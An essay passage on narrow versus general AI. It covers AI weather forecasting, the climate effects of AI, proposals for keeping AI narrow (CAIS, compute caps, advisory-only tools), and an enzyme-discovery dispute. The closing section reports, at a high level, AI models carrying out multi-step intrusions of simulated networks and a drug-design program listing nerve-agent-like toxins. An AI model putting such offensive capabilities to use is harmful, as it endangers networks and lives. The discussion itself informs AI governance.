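In July 2025, the centre added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show the range of possible weather. According to ECMWF (2025), the ensemble was also up to 20 percent better on measures such as surface temperature, but ran at a lower resolution. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* says that a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics chip.

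The phrase "up to" marks the best result, not the average. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports gains of up to 25 percent, but the AI does worse than the physics-based ensemble at some heights, for example on temperature about 16 kilometres up. The AI also still depends on physics-based models. It was trained on a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with such a model, and it takes its starting conditions from ECMWF's existing system.

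Rare events are a more serious weakness. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking extremes, a finding that one of the researchers called a "warning shot" against replacing those models too quickly. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes a related study that found neural networks can't forecast events beyond the range of their training data.

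This is a data ceiling like the one Ord describes, but it is less strict than it sounds, because a model can sometimes learn about an event that is unprecedented in one region from similar events elsewhere. For example, the global record contained events similar to Dubai's extreme rainfall in 2024, even though the city's own record did not.

Cheap forecasts could help people who have never had good ones, such as farmers waiting for the monsoon. They also help grid operators plan for changes in wind and sunshine, so fewer gas plants need to run in reserve. But wind farms still have to be built, and a storm warning saves lives only if people receive it and can leave.

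### The two-week limit

The atmosphere may limit how far ahead weather can be forecast, just as chance limits social prediction. Forecasters usually put the limit at about two weeks, a figure that goes back to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. In their model of the atmosphere, small errors doubled every five days.

A constant doubling time would not produce a fixed limit. The range of a forecast would be

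range = doubling time × log₂(largest useful error / starting error)

With Charney's figure, each halving of the error in the starting measurements would extend the forecast by five days, however accurate the measurements already were.

In 1969, Edward Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Small disturbances grow faster than large ones, and they feed errors into the larger weather systems. Suppose the first halving of the error adds four days to the forecast, the next adds two, the next one, and so on. Even perfect instruments could then add no more than eight days. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, a stricter meaning than the popular one.

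Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model. They ran an ordinary forecast and compared it with the actual weather. They calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error, changed those numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, fitting the first two days and then gradually longer periods.

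They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less squared error than the originals, so the typical error fell by about 63 percent. Every forecast improved by at least 77 percent. They adjusted a smaller set of 61 forecasts more precisely and over 32 days. At 15 days, these were about as accurate as ordinary forecasts at five. They stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill for 33.

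The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so the changed conditions might have been the real ones.

However, the method needs to know the weather it is supposed to predict, so these were not real forecasts. The results show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from some starting points, but not that a forecaster could find one in advance.

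The adjustments may also have worked partly by cancelling out GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, its error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Part of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only about half of the adjusted information.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and made small corrections to GraphCast for each forecast. This helped about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had, so we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the starting conditions or the model had been wrong. They then allowed a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts, and the gap between the two models'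 improvements shrank from 64 percent to 10 percent. This suggests that some of the adjustments corrected real errors in the record of the weather.

### Models without butterflies

A deeper objection is that GraphCast may lack the mechanism behind the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that AI weather models don't show the butterfly effect. Errors still grow in these models, but tiny ones don't grow faster than larger ones.

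Forecasting the weather backwards gave one sign that something was missing. Friction and mixing destroy information, so using the ordinary equations to calculate yesterday's weather from today's makes errors grow rapidly. An AI model trained to predict backwards was still skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simple artificial atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables showed a butterfly-like effect and failed when run backwards, as physics predicts. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at longer intervals.

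Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time did so for only two days, and its small errors grew much more like those in physics-based models. Leaving out the details seems to help because the model learns their average effect without their rapid errors.

Vonich and Hakim point out that their forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not another run of the same model. They take this as a sign that small disturbances affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. But a model without the butterfly effect could follow the weather that actually occurred even if a slightly different start would have sent the real atmosphere somewhere else. The result weakens the case for a forecasting limit at exactly two weeks, but it can't establish a new one.

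Estimates of the forecasting limit from other methods also vary. Experiments with detailed physics-based models have put it at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics, while Physics World reports an estimate of 129 days. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* that many AI models become unstable when they run well beyond 15 days.

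Predictions of a ceiling on weather forecasting have been badly wrong before. Today's models learn to forecast from 40 years of records, whereas an earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of them. The estimate assumed that a program would search for a past day almost identical to today, but neural networks learn general patterns from days that are only partly alike.

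### Emissions saved and emissions caused

There are two estimates from 2025 of how much AI could help the climate by 2035. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* looked at existing applications, such as software that runs factories, vehicles and buildings more efficiently. It found that widespread use could cut carbon dioxide by 1.4 billion tonnes a year, around 5 percent of energy-related emissions, not counting any scientific breakthroughs.

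The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, in *Green and intelligent*, got a higher figure of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes, counting other greenhouse gases as well. That is roughly 6 to 10 percent of the world's present emissions. They looked at only three sectors:

- Electricity could save about 1.8 billion tonnes, mainly because AI would help grids get more from wind and solar power.
- Meat and dairy could save 0.9 to 3.0 billion, if AI helped companies develop substitutes that people wanted to eat.
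- Cars and other light vehicles could save 0.5 to 0.6 billion, through shared journeys and faster adoption of electric vehicles.

Data centres cause emissions too, mostly through the electricity they use.

| Billion tonnes a year in 2035 | International Energy Agency | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions saved | 1.4 | 3.2 to 5.4 |
| Emissions from data centres | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
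| Net saving | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.6 to 5.0 |

The net saving is positive in every case, but the savings are less certain than the amount subtracted for data centres. Companies are already building the data centres, while the savings depend on millions of households and businesses changing what they do. The agency warned that nothing currently ensures such widespread adoption. However, its data centre figures include those that would exist without AI, so subtracting them in full slightly understates the net saving from AI.

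Some savings could also lead to extra energy use. If driverless cars make travel cheaper and more pleasant, people may travel further or stop taking the bus.

Food accounts for more than half of the upper end of Stern's range, and the slowest step there is probably changing people's habits. For electricity, the slowest step is often expanding the grid. The International Energy Agency reported in 2023 that new power lines often take 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, while a new wind or solar farm takes 1 to 5. Software can help existing lines carry more power, but it can't speed up court cases over new ones.

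The switch to electric cars is limited by how long the old cars last. If people replace one car in 15 each year, then even if every new car were electric from the start of 2026, only 60 percent of cars would be electric nine years later. In 2024, a little over a fifth of new cars were electric.

### Whether new technology is what the climate needs

Many people who work on climate policy think the world already has most of the technology it needs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2022 that measures costing no more than $100 per tonne could at least halve global emissions from their 2019 level by 2030. These included solar and wind power, better insulation and an end to deforestation. Governments have not adopted them on anything like that scale, which suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle.

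*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, applies this argument even to machines far more intelligent than people. Slowing climate change takes coordination among many parties who usually follow their own short-term interests, and there may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and arrives in time. The chapter therefore opposes raising emissions now in the hope that a future AI will undo the damage. The objection applies more strongly to narrow systems, since a program that designs battery materials can't negotiate a treaty.

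Cheaper technology changes what is in people's interest. If clean steel costs $100 a tonne more than ordinary steel, a country that switches alone puts its own industry at a disadvantage, so it waits for others to agree. It would need no agreement if clean steel were $10 cheaper. This has already happened with solar power, whose electricity fell in cost by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. Countries with little interest in climate policy now install it because it is cheap.

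Existing technology is also less likely to be enough for the later emissions cuts. In 2023, the International Energy Agency estimated that about 35 percent of the reductions needed to reach net zero by 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market. Emissions from steel, cement and long-distance flights are among the hardest to cut, and a new material or chemical process could help substantially.

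But clean power can be cheaper than a new coal plant and still not close an old one. The old plant's owner has already paid for it and will keep selling electricity as long as the price covers fuel and upkeep. To replace an old plant early, clean power has to cost less to build and run than the plant costs to run. Otherwise, a government has to force the closure or pay for it, and answer to the people whose jobs depend on the plant.

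## Proposals to build narrow systems instead of general ones

The programs that control plasmas and forecast the weather are narrow because their builders wanted a particular job done. Some people would like the most advanced AI to stay narrow too, whether or not general intelligence has a ceiling. Many of them think machines could become far more intelligent than people, and they want the benefits of superhuman skill without building a machine that intelligent.

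### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler objects to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself. He argues that people value AI for the jobs it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that a large collection of separate services could do all of those jobs. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

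Each service has a bounded task. A translation service, for example, takes in text, outputs a translation and then stops. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and engineering, but if developers trained it for efficiency as well as quality, it would use that knowledge only to translate. Developers could also restrict the information a service receives, control what it remembers between jobs, or use independent systems to check its work for faults.

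Drexler thinks there is little reason to build a self-modifying agent when services can do the same work more safely, so nobody would have to enforce the choice of services over agents. But someone who wants to make money without supervising anything might well prefer an agent that finds its own opportunities. Drexler expects people to build general agents unless someone prevents it, and he admits that advanced services would make them easier to build.

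CAIS wouldn't prevent a fast takeoff either. AI research consists of tasks, such as designing and testing networks, so services could take it over one task at a time. Drexler calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, because no system has to modify itself and engineers would use each generation of services to build the next. He thinks this basic research could safely run fast with little human guidance, as long as people closely direct how its results are used.

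### Limits set by governments or by a company

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, proposes legal limits on AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would stop developers from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans. He would allow AlphaFold, because it is neither general nor autonomous, and self-driving cars, because they are autonomous but can only drive.

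He proposes four measures:

- Companies would report how much computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would cap both amounts, through the law and through security features built into chips.
- Developers who combined the three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from this rule.
- The most capable systems would need strong safety guarantees before anyone built or released them, and specialised systems would face lighter rules.

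Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through them, first nationally and later by international agreement.

A cap on computing power is fairly easy to check, but it limits a system's size, not its generality. It would also have to come down over time. Tadepalli's combined estimate is that AI becomes about two and a half times more efficient each year. If that continued for five years, a developer under a fixed cap could do what now takes about a hundred times the cap.

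In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says that Microsoft's AI division, which he leads, will build systems for specific fields and restrict their autonomy. He rejects the idea of a race to AGI, although *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) presented the plan as Microsoft's entry into one. Suleyman admits that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. He says that solving this would take coordination among companies and governments, but he doesn't propose a rule that would bind Microsoft's competitors.

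His main example is medical diagnosis. *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged about 20 percent. The doctors had to work without the colleagues and reference books they would normally use. Microsoft says the system needs testing in real clinics before anyone relies on it.

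MAI-DxO is also a doubtful example of a narrow system. Its job is narrow, but it works by directing general-purpose language models that play several doctors discussing a patient. Another of Suleyman's priorities, a personal companion that helps people learn, work and feel supported, is hard to describe as narrow at all.

### Specialisation for better results

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, recommend specialisation mainly because they think it works better. They accept Chollet's view that human minds are specialised too, and argue that a system with a fixed amount of computing power can do better by focusing on one task than by covering many unrelated ones. Tasks can also interfere with each other during training, a problem called negative transfer. Some large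 models reduce it by using only some of their parts for each query, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as a sign that even general-looking systems specialise internally.

Their goal is still broad, though. "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" could learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and would also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. A system that can learn almost any useful skill quickly is general in the ordinary sense, even if its builders divide it into specialised parts.

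Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every possible environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but people can still be much more general than a chess engine.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | Main benefits promised |
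|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Each service's task, information and resources | Nobody, since developers should prefer services anyway | Any service people want, at a superhuman level |
| Aguirre | Computing power, and the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Governments | Better medicine, science, education and democratic processes |
| Suleyman | A system's field and its autonomy | Microsoft, for its own systems | Expert diagnosis everywhere, cheap clean energy before 2040, personal companions |
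| Goldfeder and colleagues | Nothing by rule, but each part would specialise | Nobody | Superhuman skill at useful tasks, including some that people can't do |

### Whether advice is enough

One way to keep a system under control is to let it give advice and leave the decisions to people. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that such tools will lose out to systems that act on their own.

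Part of his argument is about speed. Suppose a program makes a recommendation in one second and a person takes ten minutes to check it. In an eight-hour day, the two together can make at most 48 decisions, and a faster program would hardly help. The program alone could make 28,800. If most of its decisions are good, a company that stops checking them gains a huge advantage.

Gwern also argued that systems that act can learn more, because they can choose which experiments to run or which examples to study and then observe the results. AlphaGo Zero did this by producing its own training games.

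Gwern's argument is strong against tools that only advise, but it doesn't show that a system has to be general. AlphaGo Zero is narrow, and so is the learned controller for tokamaks, which has to act so fast that advice to a human operator would be useless. Aguirre's rules would allow both systems.

The argument is stronger for broad jobs, such as running a company, where deciding what to do next draws on many fields. Drexler replies that there is little reason to hand strategic decisions over to AI, because speed matters less, the stakes are higher, and people can judge the advice for themselves. This is plausible for a merger that takes months to plan, but less convincing for AI research, where a company that waits for human approval at every step could fall behind one that doesn't.

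### General models against specialists

General models have outperformed specialised ones several times. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, drawing about half its training text from finance. Researchers soon found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several financial tests. Later that year, Microsoft researchers used carefully designed prompts to get 90.2 percent from GPT-4 on a set of medical exam questions. Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, had scored 86.5 percent. In mathematics, two specialised Google DeepMind programs reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad, and OpenAI's more general model reached gold a year later.

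These contests don't refute Goldfeder and colleagues' claim about systems with the same budget, because developers of general models can usually afford far more computing power than developers of narrow ones. Their budgets are larger because a company can sell one general model to banks, hospitals and law firms, so it can spend more on that model than any one of these industries would spend on its own.

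Specialized systems still outperform general ones where the data aren't mainly text or the answer has to come very quickly. No general model is known to match Stockfish at chess without running a chess engine. Weather models learn from grids of measurements instead of text. A large language model takes longer to produce one word than the plasma controller takes to make a decision.

The evidence from biology is more mixed. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that general models designed working binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets in a test. Depending on the set-up, 22 to 35 percent of individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. Two outside laboratories tested the binders, but the results had not been through outside peer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says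 Claude designed working protein binders*. The comparison is also rough, because some targets are much easier than others. Finding a binder is also only an early step in making a drug.

In the chemistry test, Claude wrote a report in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. A chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour to do the work, so most of the four days were probably spent on other things. Claude was at most about two and a half times faster than a chemist doing the work.

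A general model can also run specialised programs, which makes it hard to say which kind of system produced a result. In a post on Anthropic's website, the researcher Laura Luebbert describes asking several AI agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When her team gave them a program made for the job, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. The general models could understand the request, but they needed a narrow tool to retrieve the sequences accurately.

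### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists gave AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to search genetic databases for more. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and reported it to the scientists. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method.

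A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They hadn't published their findings but had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it for their work. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

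According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only to have discovered the pattern beside it. Mestre says his team found that pattern more than a year earlier. He was also struck that Claude had used a 2022 experiment that his team had analysed for the same purpose. This could be a coincidence, since people who study the same viruses are likely to use the same public data.

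Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggests. Some evidence supports this. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that Anthropic's paper has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists. A company Mestre had advised also filed a patent application covering the enzymes in 2023. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so a model could have learned about the enzymes without access to anyone's private chats.

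The agents still did a substantial part of the work. They wrote their own search software, judged which results were interesting and spotted a pattern that is hard to distinguish from random DNA. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. But the company hasn't published its exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how far the experts steered the search. A better test would be to publish the prompts and the agents' full records, then repeat the search with instructions from someone who knew little about these viruses.

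People had apparently found the pattern before Claude did, so even if Claude found it without help, the case is better evidence of speed than of superhuman insight. Nobody has yet shown what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Finding out will take laboratory experiments, which the agents can't run on their own.

### When joined services become a general system

The search also makes general and narrow systems harder to separate, because general agents built a narrow tool as soon as they needed one. A related question is whether narrow services could become general when combined.

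Drexler accepts that a complete set of narrow AI services would together have general intelligence, almost by definition. He treats "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as effectively equivalent to "general" in AGI, and a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the rest. He denies only that the whole would have to behave like a single agent with its own goals.

An unfamiliar task would be a good test of whether a group of narrow systems is general when combined. Suppose a hospital has separate AI services for diagnosing patients, scheduling staff and ordering drugs. With a flood coming, the manager asks the combined system to plan an evacuation, which none of the services was built to do. If the system can only pass requests to existing services, it is still a collection of narrow tools. If it works out what it lacks, builds the missing parts and produces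 a good plan about as quickly as capable people would, it is general by any useful definition. It would have to do this for many different tasks, since its builders might have prepared it for a particular one.

Researchers could also replace the coordinating program with a simple menu. If the system then failed at unfamiliar tasks, its generality came mostly from the coordinator. In many current products the coordinator is a large language model, so these systems already contain a general component.

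Joining services creates a problem of reliability. Goldfeder and colleagues cite LeCun's argument that errors build up in language models. If each word has a chance e of sending the answer irreversibly wrong, the chance that an answer of n words is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula applies to a chain of services if nothing catches their mistakes. Ten services that are each right 95 percent of the time would all be right only 60 percent of the time. But OpenAI's model could hardly have produced a correct proof of 1,147 pages if none of its mistakes could be corrected. Whether joined services can do long and complicated jobs therefore depends on how well they check each other, and checking is easier in mathematics than in a hospital.

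Combined systems also make Aguirre's rules hard to apply. A regulator who examined each service separately might find none that was autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once, even if the combined system was. Aguirre would allow combinations that remain under human oversight, so someone would have to inspect the whole system and decide whether that oversight was real. Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

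### The harm a single skill can do

A narrow system built for hacking could be very dangerous. In 2026, tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute found that some leading AI models could carry an attack on a simulated company network through many steps, from the first break-in to control of the network. No staff defended these networks, so a well-defended company would be a harder target. The models tested were general, but an attacker needs only their hacking ability, so a narrow program with that ability alone would be almost as dangerous.

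Drug design has the same problem, because the knowledge that helps a chemist avoid poisons also helps someone find them. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported having their design program search for toxic molecules instead of rejecting them. In less than six hours, it listed 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be as deadly. The program was about as narrow as AI gets, though someone would still have to make a substance on the list before it could be used as a weapon. For similar reasons, Anthropic blocked protein design on Claude Fable 5, even though the company was promoting what its other models could do in that field.

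Some of the harm would come from services that people welcome, rather than from attackers. Drexler warns of games designed to be addictive and news feeds that show whatever holds attention. These systems would be doing what their owners built them to do, so limiting their autonomy wouldn't help much.

Aguirre claims only that people can govern the risks of narrow systems as they govern those of other powerful technologies, not that narrow systems are safe. That would require rules based on what a system can do as well as how general it is, because lighter regulation for all narrow systems would also cover the program that listed nerve agents.
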